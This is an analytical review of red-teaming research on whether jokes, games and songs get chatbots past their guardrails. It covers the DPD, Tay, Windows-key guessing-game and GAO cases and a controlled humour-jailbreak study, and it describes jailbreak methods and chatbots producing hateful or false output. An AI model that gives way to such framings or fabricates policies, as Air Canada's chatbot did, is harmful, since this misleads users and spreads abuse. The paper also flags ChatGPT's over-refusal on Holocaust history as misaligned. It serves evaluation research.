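# Humour, games and chatbot guardrails: what red-teaming with playful prompts shows

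## How chatbot guardrails work and how they are tested

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Developers do not want these models to produce certain content, such as instructions for making a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop such content, whether the developer trains it into the model or adds it as a filter around the model. The guardrail that users meet most often is the refusal, in which the model declines a request. People have looked for ways past refusals since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. One method is playful framing, in which the tester presents the request as a joke, a game, a poem or something equally light-hearted.

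### The layers of protection

A language model starts out with no refusals. It learns from vast amounts of internet text, including some harmful material that developers' filters miss. Safety training then teaches it to refuse. Developers show the model conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, ask it questions it should decline, and adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) when it answers anyway. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, stressed in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that the underlying knowledge remains: "It's not as if you're removing the information about how to build bombs." Training changes the model's tendency to give the information out, which can vary with the wording of the request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)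 acknowledges that no training process covers every situation that arises in real use, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

Developers also give their models standing instructions in addition to training them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook that the company trains its models to follow, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in conversation. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can change, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can displace them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly separates hard constraints, which hold whatever anyone says,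 from defaults that businesses and users can adjust. Businesses usually adjust these defaults in the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's messages.

Playful requests are therefore supposed to change a chatbot's behaviour, up to a point. It would be a problem if a joke shifted a root rule as easily as a guideline. No mechanism within the model prevents this, because the rules and the system prompt work only through the model's trained tendency to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the rulebook.

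Classifiers, which form a separate layer, are models that only sort text, in this case into harmful and harmless. They can stop an exchange that the chatbot would have allowed. An earlier system at Anthropic checked the prompt with one classifier and the reply with another, and testers got past it with replies that looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for the pair, an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt while the chatbot is still writing. In the production version, a check on the chatbot's internal activity, which takes very little compute, covers every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that takes more compute.

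On real traffic this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the earlier one. A low rate matters because a filter that flags too much causes over-refusal, blocking harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Human testers attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours, and none found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts working outside the bounty programme did break an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result is good evidence about requests for weapons information, but it doesn't show how chatbots handle racist jokes, which this filter isn't designed to catch.

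Anyone who reports that a joke "got past the guardrails" should say which guardrails were in place. Many experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models often run without a filter, in which case the experiment tests little beyond safety training. A commercial chatbot may have every layer of protection in place, and its developer relies on this. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence.

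### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce content its guardrails are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work once, on one request. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a domain, which is a far more serious finding. Early users of ChatGPT often asked it to pretend to be a chatbot without rules. Developers updated their models to block known tricks and users found new ones, a cycle that Science News compares to whack-a-mole. Researchers offer competing explanations for why rewording a request can get past guardrails.

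Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American military exercises during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal teams, which belong to the developer, from external teams, made up of outsiders who sometimes work with the developer. An internal team can start early and handle trade secrets. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks, such as expertise in medicine or regional politics, and reduce the conflict of interest when a company tests its own product. In one case, red-teamers found a category of visual synonyms that got past the block on sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened the block before release.

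External red-teaming does not require the developer's permission. Its most open form is public probing, in which anyone with access to the product tries to break it and publishes the results. Organised contests offer prizes for doing this under some rules. Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs of testing at each stage. Only the released product has every safeguard running, so attacks on it show most accurately what users face. But public probing finds problems only after users have had access, and publishing a new method of attack can help people with worse intentions. The findings also become outdated, because developers keep changing their models after release. Someone who sees only the chat window can rarely tell which layer of safeguards failed.

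### Offensive output and dangerous output

Jailbreak reports often label both a racist joke and a bomb recipe "harmful output", but a playful framing affects the two quite differently.

Offensive content includes slurs, stereotypes and hateful jokes, and its severity depends on who says it, about whom, and why. OpenAI forbids content that demeans people for a protected trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation, but it lets a model quote a line of extremist propaganda to a user who wants to know why such language does damage. In OpenAI's examples on humour, the chatbot should roast a short, balding computer science professor who asks for it, and a refusal counts as a violation. The chatbot should not write new taunts for a user who wants more to use on a gay schoolmate, who has not agreed to be a target.

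Dangerous information means detailed, usable steps toward serious harm. OpenAI allows no exception for it on historical or informational grounds, and treats content in cipher or another language as equivalent to the plain version. The same reasoning would apply to a recipe written in rhyme. Context still matters, and Anthropic asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message. Most people who ask which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas are curious or want to avoid an accident, so Claude can name the chemicals and explain the risk. It should be more hesitant when someone demands step-by-step instructions. A light tone makes very little difference, though. If a user mentions wanting to kill his sister, Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he then claims to have been joking.

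When a prompt framed as a joke produces a stereotype, the guardrail may have failed, or the model may have read a comic context correctly. That doubt mostly disappears when the prompt produces working instructions for a weapon. The ambiguity also makes guardrail failures harder to measure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that studies seldom define what counts as undesirable behaviour, and that this is especially troublesome for contested categories such as stereotyping and hate speech. They also found problems in the test questions themselves. Of ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity, they judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to break no rule.

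### What an attack success rate counts

Most experiments boil their results down to an attack success rate: the share of disallowed requests for which the tested method obtains disallowed content. The rate counts requests, whereas the name suggests that it counts attacks. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 20%. Now let the researcher make five attempts and count the request as broken when any of them succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, about 0.33, so the rate becomes

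1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

A jailbreak method that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the method itself has not improved. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the probability of success on each attempt and K is the number of attempts.

Requests differ in difficulty, which changes the calculation. If half the requests succeeded on 40% of attempts and the other half never did, the average success rate per attempt would still be 20%, but only about 46% of the requests would succeed at least once in five attempts. Nobody can convert between the per-attempt and per-request rates without knowing how the successes are spread across requests.

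Some published comparisons are unfair because one attack gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which an attack with 392 tries at each request scored 89% and an attack with a single try scored 31%. They also sent requests with no attack to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The requests came from the same set as the doubtful political ones, which probably inflates both numbers. A tester who tries ten jokes and reports the one that worked therefore has to show that sending the plain request ten times would have done worse.

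The choice of denominator can also make a figure look tiny. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's older classifiers over 695,000 queries, which Cunningham and colleagues report as roughly 0.019 per thousand queries. Each of the 13 attacks drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Somebody has to label each reply as a success or a failure. With thousands of replies, researchers usually give the work to a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's reply counts as harmful. A cruder method, keyword matching, counts every reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests for each, and scored the outcome by keyword matching, by a classifier trained on human preferences, and by a judge model.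 Averaged over the three models, some of their attack success rates were:

| Form of the request | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into a little-used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Set inside a fictional scene | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Reworded persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation drops from the best of the eight attacks to the worst. When the researchers read a sample of 50 translated replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The fiction results are a concern for research on jokes, because the trained classifier flagged none of the replies as harmful while the judge model flagged more than a third. Without human labels, we can't tell which was more accurate.

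Judge models have known weaknesses. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) finds that they separate refusals from harmful replies well but overrate the harmfulness of replies that cheerfully say "sure, here is a guide" and then provide nothing. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that small changes in formatting or phrasing can alter their verdicts, and that no configuration it tested was consistently robust. *Say It Differently* (2025), a study of how linguistic style affects refusals, finds judges dependable on explicit harm but notes that their reliability on rhetorically framed content, a category that includes jokes and verse, remains little studied.

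Test results also depend on the researchers' scoring rules. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the judge could label a reply as harmful, partial, a refusal or confused, and the researchers counted partial answers as harmful. They chose this rule after the judge had labelled the replies. A stricter test is available for dangerous information. The graders in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) look for concrete steps and compare each reply with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, but it is hard to imagine a similar checklist for a hateful joke.

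Even a fairly accurate judge can create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. For one system, the judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 30% of the good replies, which gives a measured failure rate of 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46%. The same thing can happen between two ways of asking, if comic replies confuse the judge more than plain ones do.

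Comparisons between models seem to stay fairly stable when the judge changes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with both a keyword judge and a model judge. The levels differed, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found the same model weakest under all three scoring methods, but the order of the attacks changed. This evidence suggests that studies of playful framing, which compare ways of asking, are more sensitive to the choice of judge than comparisons between models.

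Two questions remain about the evidence on jokes, games and verse. The first is whether playful framing weakens guardrails, meaning that it obtains disallowed content more often than the plain request would with the same number of tries and an equally reliable judge. The second is what a successful attempt tells us about the system. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming serves as an existence proof and never tries to measure anything. One screenshot is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how many of the next thousand users would get the same reply.

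## Case reports: what individual testers got chatbots to produce

Much of the public evidence about guardrails comes from case reports, in which one person or a small team gets a striking reply out of a chatbot and publishes it. The best-known cases range from a Microsoft chatbot that began making racist statements in 2016 to a US government audit released in November 2026. In several of these cases, it is doubtful that playfulness caused what the chatbot said.

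### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company built it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 with amusing replies. In less than 24 hours Tay became racist, Holocaust-denying and Hitler-loving, according to the technology site Motherboard. eWeek reports that Tay first parroted other users, then generated racially charged messages of its own.

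Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by the research executive Peter Lee, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which Lee did not specify. He wrote that the company had filtered Tay, run user studies and stress-tested it under various conditions, but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. Microsoft had also drawn confidence from XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which some 40 million people were using. The company took Tay offline, then accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing on 30 March. Drug-related tweets followed, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

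Tay is weak evidence about playful framing, though it often appears in histories of jailbreaking. The chatbot itself was playful, and nobody at Microsoft claimed that the attackers had disguised their requests as jokes. Tay also came out more than six years before ChatGPT, and Lee describes filtering as its protection, so we can't learn from this case whether a joke weakens a trained refusal. The case shows that strangers can find within a day what a company's own testing missed. Lee concluded that developers have to improve such systems with many people and often in public, and later advocates of public probing make the same argument.

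### Songs and fairy tales from ChatGPT

The most detailed early case appeared on 1 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. In *It Was Smart for an AI*, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) tested whether ChatGPT would write offensive content despite its assurances that it wouldn't. Eve Gaumond was a graduate student at Laval University in Canada who had helped develop language models. Benjamin Wittes was editor in chief of Lawfare, the legal and national security site that published the essay.

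Wittes had started in December 2022 by asking for antisemitic poems. ChatGPT kept refusing, and at most wrote a poem about a banker with a big nose, without drawing any conclusion from that feature. Gaumond then asked for a song whose title implied that a clever woman was an exception. ChatGPT either refused or wrote anthems about women overcoming prejudice. She kept asking for things to go worse for the heroine, and the seventh prompt produced a song in which women could not keep up with men, though it still ended on an encouraging note. By the following morning, ChatGPT gave her only encouraging responses, however hard she pushed.

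The essay presents this as a trick that worked, but persistence explains the result at least as well as the musical format does. The tester had asked for a song from the first prompt onward, while the replies were still harmless. By the seventh prompt, instructions about the heroine's failures had accumulated.

Gaumond also asked for a story about a man driving trains in Germany in February 1942. In ChatGPT's version, he carried troops, supplies and civilians. It left out the Jews whom such trains carried to their deaths, even when she hinted heavily. The authors blamed the rules against offensive content. If they were right, a guardrail meant to prevent bigotry pushed the chatbot toward something resembling Holocaust denial, a much worse kind of over-refusal than declining to tell a joke.

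About a month later Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for the Lawfare podcast. Its answers ruled out the sexist song, a speech about Jews in the voice of the SS leader Heinrich Himmler, and anything that trivialised the Holocaust. Wittes had misremembered the speech, which another user had obtained in the voice of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, but ChatGPT answered as though the Himmler version were real. A chatbot's account of its own rules is predicted text like the rest of its output. These assurances were therefore poor evidence about the guardrails, but they gave Gaumond three statements to check.

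The song took her two attempts. A haiku with the same title was harmless, but a rap was arguably more sexist than anything from December and came with a note that the phrase reinforces gender bias.

A plain request involving Himmler failed. But after some indirect questions about history, ChatGPT turned his 1943 speech at Posen, in which he discussed the extermination of the Jews, into a film scene. The text then turned orange and a message appeared at the bottom of the page, which suggests that a separate check had flagged the scene, though only after Gaumond could read it. It is hard to say how serious a failure this was. The speech is a historical document, and ChatGPT had already quoted from it in answer to an ordinary question. The screenplay added invented lines and an applauding crowd, but a serious film about the Holocaust might contain such a scene, and OpenAI's current rulebook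 allows a model to quote extremist propaganda for a user who wants to understand it.

In the third test, which went furthest, Gaumond began with neutral questions about the war and then asked for the events to be retold as a Leonard Cohen song, a Kanye West song and a Walt Disney story. All three versions expressed grief for the victims. The authors objected to the West version because West himself had praised the Nazis, but they conceded that its message, read alone, was "never again". A judge model that saw only the lyrics would have little reason to flag them.

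She then turned to Babi Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where the Nazis and local collaborators shot more than 33,000 Jews in two days in 1941. A Disney-style version was again mournful. A retelling modelled on *The Three Little Pigs* cast the murdered Jews as the pigs, an insult the Nazis had used. Gaumond and Wittes found this story so offensive that they declined to print it in full.

ChatGPT attached a note calling such treatment of the Holocaust disrespectful. When Gaumond asked for another version built on a stereotype about greed, it refused. It then refused to write a plain Disney version of the massacre, which it had written minutes earlier. The objections and refusal already in the conversation may have influenced the later reply, or the difference may have been chance. Testers who made only the first or only the last Disney request would have reported opposite findings.

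The hateful content in the Babi Yar story came from the fairy tale format. The facts of Babi Yar are in any encyclopedia, but the format brought in pigs, and casting the victims as pigs made the story hateful. A weapon recipe in rhyme is different, because someone can strip out the rhyme and still have the recipe. Gaumond also never tried a blunt request for a story that trivialised a death camp, because the authors expected a refusal, so their most shocking result has no plain request to compare it with.

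The essay quotes no response from OpenAI. The authors suspected that the company had adjusted ChatGPT overnight in December, and by the time of the retest the train story did mention Jewish passengers on their way to concentration camps. An update would explain both changes, but ordinary variation between replies would also explain at least the December one, and the authors did not know what part human moderators might have played. They do have good evidence that in early 2023 a user with some skill and patience could get ChatGPT to write degrading material that it refused to write when asked directly.

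### The delivery company's chatbot

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was trying to find a missing parcel. The customer service chatbot of DPD, a European delivery company, could not help him or connect him with a human. Fortune (2024) reports that he then asked it for a joke. The chatbot soon called itself useless and DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", swore at him, and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was. His 18 January post about the exchange went viral.

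The joke came first, but Beauchamp may not have needed it to loosen the chatbot's behaviour. According to a University of Sydney (2026) article looking back at corporate chatbot failures, he asked directly for a poem criticising the company and then asked the chatbot to swear, and it did both.

In a statement that TechInformed carried, DPD instead attributed the behaviour to an error that occurred after a system update, and said it had run an AI element in its chat successfully for a number of years. It disabled the element immediately, according to Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear*. DPD has an obvious interest in blaming an update, but the explanation is plausible, and a screenshot can't rule it out. If the update had removed whatever kept the chatbot polite, any customer who asked it to swear that day might have got the same reply.

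The stakes were also low. Businesses prohibit chatbots from swearing or insulting the company to protect their reputation, and many general-purpose chatbots will do both on request. A more damaging corporate failure happened without anyone trying to provoke it. In 2022 a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's chatbot a question, and it told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. According to the University of Sydney article, no such policy existed, and Moffatt sued and won.

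### The guessing game and the Windows keys

0DIN is a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws in AI. In July 2025 it published a case in which a researcher used a guessing game to extract Windows product keys from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys* (Figueroa, 2025) dates the researcher's submission to 2024. The model had to hold a secret for the player to guess, and the rules of the game led it to reveal a key.

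Figueroa calls the Windows keys valid but doesn't explain how anyone checked them or what they would unlock. He also says that they were not unique and that people commonly see them on public forums, so the model reproduced strings that were already public. He suggests that their familiarity may have led the model to misjudge how sensitive they were. The guardrail against giving out product keys did fail, but a determined searcher could have found most of what the model revealed.

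The game was only one part of the attack. The researcher disguised the sensitive words to make a filter less likely to recognise them, and the rules pressed the model to take part and answer truthfully. Figueroa says the playful frame made the request seem harmless, but in the same post he also says the guardrails failed because they did not account for the disguised wording. These explanations call for different remedies, since a better filter might catch disguised words without stopping a playful frame from making a request seem harmless.

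An ablation, which repeats an experiment with one ingredient removed, could separate the effect of the game from that of the disguised wording. It would need at least four conditions: the plain request, the request as a game, the request with disguised wording, and the request with both. If the success rates were 5%, 10%, 60% and 65%, in that order, the game would have added only five percentage points to the combined attack. If they were 5%, 10%, 10% and 65%, neither ingredient would do much alone, but the combination would. In the published case, the guardrails reportedly blocked direct requests and the combined attack succeeded, which is consistent with both sets of rates.

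Figueroa gives no success rate for any condition. He says that the guardrails sometimes blocked the game and that the researcher could often get through by trying again, but he doesn't say how many attempts this took. He expects the technique could be adapted to obtain adult content, malicious links or personal information, but he reports no test of this. Obtaining personal information would be much more serious than obtaining these keys, because the keys were not private and a person's address may be.

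### The government's covert tests

In the spring of 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok would help someone plan a terrorist attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four produced information that could feasibly help with such an attack. Two of the tests concerned an explosive device and two the electrical grid.

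*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigators assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random and tested each platform once. They did not disclose which company's product gave which result, so the findings cannot be used to rank the four. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It found the plans viable overall, although *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions errors about local roads and sightlines. GAO was concerned that the platforms took less than 12 hours to assemble existing information that a person might have needed weeks or months to put together.

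In every test the prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, removed content or a suspended account, and the investigators then got around them with what GAO calls common techniques. Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary on the full report, that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from a federal standards agency, a nonprofit research organisation and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They succeeded after improvising follow-ups adapted to each chatbot's answers.

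GAO withheld its techniques, so outsiders cannot be certain whether the testers needed playful prompts. The best public clue is Anthropic's letter to the agency. According to Mascaro, the company does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Such a lie need not be playful, and the public account mentions no joke, game or poem. The tests are therefore evidence that guardrails on dangerous information can fail in 2026, but not that playfulness makes them fail.

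Anthropic also said that it could not verify the findings. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three, or under 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO, however, counted its one test of ChatGPT as a success for the investigators.

Both counts can be accurate. OpenAI graded individual replies, while GAO graded what a whole conversation yielded, which is what matters to an attacker. Three bad replies may be all an attacker needs. An attacker might also assemble a plan from replies that each look acceptable alone; a similar problem led Anthropic to build a classifier that reads prompt and reply together. OpenAI was also grading its own product, against a policy that may have changed since the tests. But GAO's investigators could not safely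 verify every step of a plan, and Brinsa reports that they called a plan viable if someone could probably act on it using what the platform had supplied. GAO's count is a better measure of the danger, while OpenAI's better shows how an ordinary reply turns out.

### How much one success can establish

A single authentic transcript proves that a failure is possible, even if the tester can't explain why it happened. Developers, who have more access to the system than outsiders do, can then look for the cause.

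Case reports are poor evidence of how often chatbots fail, mainly because of how cases reach the public. A customer whose delivery chatbot declines to swear has no reason to post the exchange. If one conversation in ten thousand went wrong, a million conversations would still produce a hundred embarrassing screenshots. Readers would see those screenshots but have no way to know how many conversations took place.

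GAO's tests are less affected by this selection. The agency chose its platforms from usage data, set a stopping rule of 24 working hours per test, and reported the outcomes of all four tests. If investigators with this skill and this much time succeed on each platform independently with probability p, the chance of four successes in four tests is p^4. For p = 0.3 that is about 0.8%, so GAO's result would be very surprising if the success rate were that low. The chance reaches 5% only when p is about 0.47. The tests are therefore decent evidence that determined investigators often succeeded against the systems of spring 2026.

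The case reports provide much less evidence about any one platform. A single success is quite compatible with a success rate of only 10%. That rate is also the chance that trained investigators succeed within hours of work, not the chance that a given message from a given user gets a harmful reply.

Case reports are weakest as evidence of what caused an output, because testers rarely try the plain request as often as the playful one. Gaumond's Himmler test comes closest to a fair comparison, because she reports that the chatbot refused the direct request. But her indirect questions approached the subject gradually over several turns, so they might have worked without the screenplay. The direct request might also have worked with more tries.

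### Do hateful jokes predict dangerous instructions?

Gaumond and Wittes treated ChatGPT's hateful stories as "just a stand-in" for output that broke whatever other rules OpenAI had set. If they could get it to express hatred of Jews, they reasoned, then someone could presumably get it to encourage suicide, explain how to build a bomb or spread disinformation.

A decent argument for this is that safety training teaches a model to decline many kinds of request, so a way of asking that defeats this training on one topic might defeat it on others. A stand-in would also let testers look for weaknesses without producing bomb instructions, much as the Windows keys let a researcher demonstrate a leak without exposing anyone's private data.

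The essay doesn't test the claim that hateful output predicts dangerous output. For that to be true, chatbots that fail on hate would have to fail on weapons more often than chatbots that don't. Gaumond and Wittes tested one chatbot, saw it fail on hate and never asked it about weapons. If every chatbot of the period could have produced a hateful fairy tale, nobody could have used that failure to identify which of them would also explain how to make a bomb. The GAO tests covered attacks but included no hateful jokes. Comparing the two cases doesn't test the claim either, because they involve different methods and different versions of the products, three years apart.

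The essay's own examples count somewhat against the claim. In December ChatGPT wrote a sexist song under pressure, but it refused to put Jews on a train in 1942 even where historical accuracy required it. At the retest it wrote the story about the pigs and then refused the one about greed. Since success with one hateful request was a poor predictor of success with the next, it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to requests about explosives.

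The guardrails also differ. Anthropic's weapons filter does not screen for stereotypes, so a racist joke does not test it. Strong protection against one type of weapon may not extend to another. GAO's scenarios involved conventional explosives, firearms and drones, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's filter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A dangerous answer also has to be correct. A model needs no special knowledge to write a degrading fairy tale, which is offensive as soon as someone reads it. But a model that no longer refuses any request about explosives may still give instructions that don't work, which is why GAO consulted a bomb squad commander. Hateful output can show that a model stopped refusing, but not whether it has dangerous knowledge.

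The claim that hateful jokes can stand in for dangerous output is best treated as a reason to test dangerous requests directly. A developer who learns that a fairy-tale format produced hateful material should try the same format on dangerous requests, with the chatbot's filters on and off, and compare the results with those from plain requests. Until someone does that, the hateful material shows only that the format can produce hateful material.

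## Controlled experiments that put a harmful request inside a joke

*Using Humor to Bypass Safety Guardrails in Large Language Models* (2025) compared plain and playful requests on equal terms, which none of the case reports did. Pedro Cisneros-Velarde, a researcher at the software company VMware, used 920 requests and four models. The joke helped a great deal against one model and hardly at all against another. Cisneros-Velarde presented the results at a workshop on language model security in Vienna in August 2025.

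### The same request, asked plainly and as a joke

The requests came from three public collections for testing refusals: JailbreakBench (100 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and AdvBench (520). The four models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Mixtral from the French company Mistral. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four are open-weight, and Cisneros-Velarde ran them on a VMware server, so the experiment tests only the refusals trained into the models.

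For the humorous condition, he placed each request word for word inside a short fixed text with a joking, confidential tone. The text had four versions, in which the answer was supposedly for the user, another person, or one of two absurd characters. Each model answered each version once, with randomness set to zero, so repeating a prompt would normally produce the same reply. A judge model then labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

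On the 100-request set, Gemma 3 27B gave unsafe answers to none of the plain requests but to 49% of them in the most effective humorous version. The rate rose from 5% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 36% to 43% for Mixtral, and only from 5% to 8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across four humorous versions, four models and three collections of requests, the humorous request drew more unsafe answers than the plain one in 42 of 48 comparisons. All six exceptions involved Llama 3.3 70B or Mixtral, and four of them came from the version in which the user wanted the answer personally.

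The 42 wins are weaker evidence than 42 independent wins would be, because all four versions are compared with the same plain-request result for each model and collection. Mixtral may also be a poor test of guardrails, because Cisneros-Velarde believes it never had safety training. Without Mixtral, the humorous request still wins 34 of 36 comparisons.

The best version of the joke raised Mixtral's score on AdvBench from 22% to 42%. If Mixtral had no trained refusals to weaken, the joke must have raised its score in some other way, perhaps by drawing more specific answers. A similar effect could then explain part of the rise in the other models. Otherwise, Mixtral must have learned to refuse some requests.

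### Which gaps could be chance

How far a gap between two percentages can be trusted depends on how much it would vary from one sample of requests to another. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, each measured on n requests, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For Llama 3.3 70B on the 100-request set, the standard error of the gap is √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. The gap is only 3 points, so the rise may be chance. For Gemma 3 27B, the gap is 49 points and the standard error is about 5, so chance can't explain the difference.

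The formula assumes two separate samples, but here the same 100 requests appear in both conditions. The comparison should therefore use the number of requests that changed from failure to success and the number that changed from success to failure. The paper reports only totals. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best case for the joke is that three requests changed to success and none changed to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. On Gemma 3 27B, no plain request had succeeded, so all 49 changes must have been toward success. Under the same assumption, the chance of all 49 going the same way is about 1 in 280 trillion.

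The humorous prompt probably affected Llama 3.3 70B as well, and the larger collections give better evidence of this. With the best version of the prompt, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 6.0% on AdvBench and from 6% to 14% on HEx-PHI, differences of about 2.6 and 3.3 standard errors. Picking the best of four versions inflates these figures somewhat, but the same version came first or equal first on all three collections. Even with that version, 86% of the HEx-PHI requests failed.

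These calculations estimate how much the results might vary with other requests, but not with other jokes. All 920 requests went into one text with small variations. On the 100-request set, the success rate for Gemma 3 27B ranged from 13% to 49% across the four versions, so a different joke might do much better or much worse.

### What the ablation removed

The humorous prompt adds a joking tone to the plain request and, in most versions, a character who wants the answer. To test whether the character alone explained the attack's success, Cisneros-Velarde removed the joking tone and kept everything else. The attack then succeeded less often in 45 of 48 comparisons, equally often in one, and more often in two. He concludes that humour is crucial to the method.

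His figures support that conclusion much better for some models than for others. Pooling the three collections, for the version that did best on every model, gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Plain request | Character, no joking tone | Character and joking tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.2% | 4.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 2.8% | 35.8% |
| Mixtral | 25.9% | 5.9% | 42.5% |
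| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 6.4% | 8.8% |

Removing the humorous tone eliminates almost the whole effect for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about half of the small gain for Llama 3.3 70B. With Mixtral, oddly, the version without the tone succeeded only 5.9% of the time, far less than the plain request at 25.9%. Something in the remaining text evidently made the model less likely to comply. Comparing that 5.9% with the joke's 42.5% therefore exaggerates how much the joke helps someone who would otherwise just ask.

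The character also mattered when the prompt had a joking tone. On the 100-request set, Gemma 3 27B answered 3% of requests with the most effective absurd character and no joking tone, 13% with the joking tone and the user as the one asking, and 49% with both the character and the tone. Roughly, each had little effect alone but a large effect in combination, a possibility that nobody tested with the Windows keys. The absurd character may make the prompt funnier. It may also make the user seem less responsible for the request.

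The ablation removed whispering and chatty, informal wording along with the laughter, so it shows that the joking tone mattered on two or three models, but not that the humour did. Perhaps the secrecy or the friendliness had more effect. The models evidently picked up the secrecy, because their replies in the excerpts that Cisneros-Velarde prints are full of stage directions about whispering, leaning in and looking around nervously. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the whispering without the laughter, keeping the laughter without the whispering, and adding a serious but friendly text of the same length.

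*Say It Differently* suggests that tone in general can affect whether a harmful request succeeds. It tested harmful requests on 16 models, using neutral wording and 11 tones, none of them humorous. Averaged over the models, on a set of 200 requests, curious wording succeeded 13.8% of the time and fearful wording 13.2%, compared with 2.8% for threats and 2.3% for passive-aggressive wording. The tones that worked best suggest a sympathetic person who needs help, and a friendly joke may give a similar impression.

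The study's largest reported gain, 57 percentage points on one small model, is much less informative because it seems to count a request as successful if any of the 11 tones worked, which gives the restyled requests 11 tries and the neutral wording only one.

### Adding more humour

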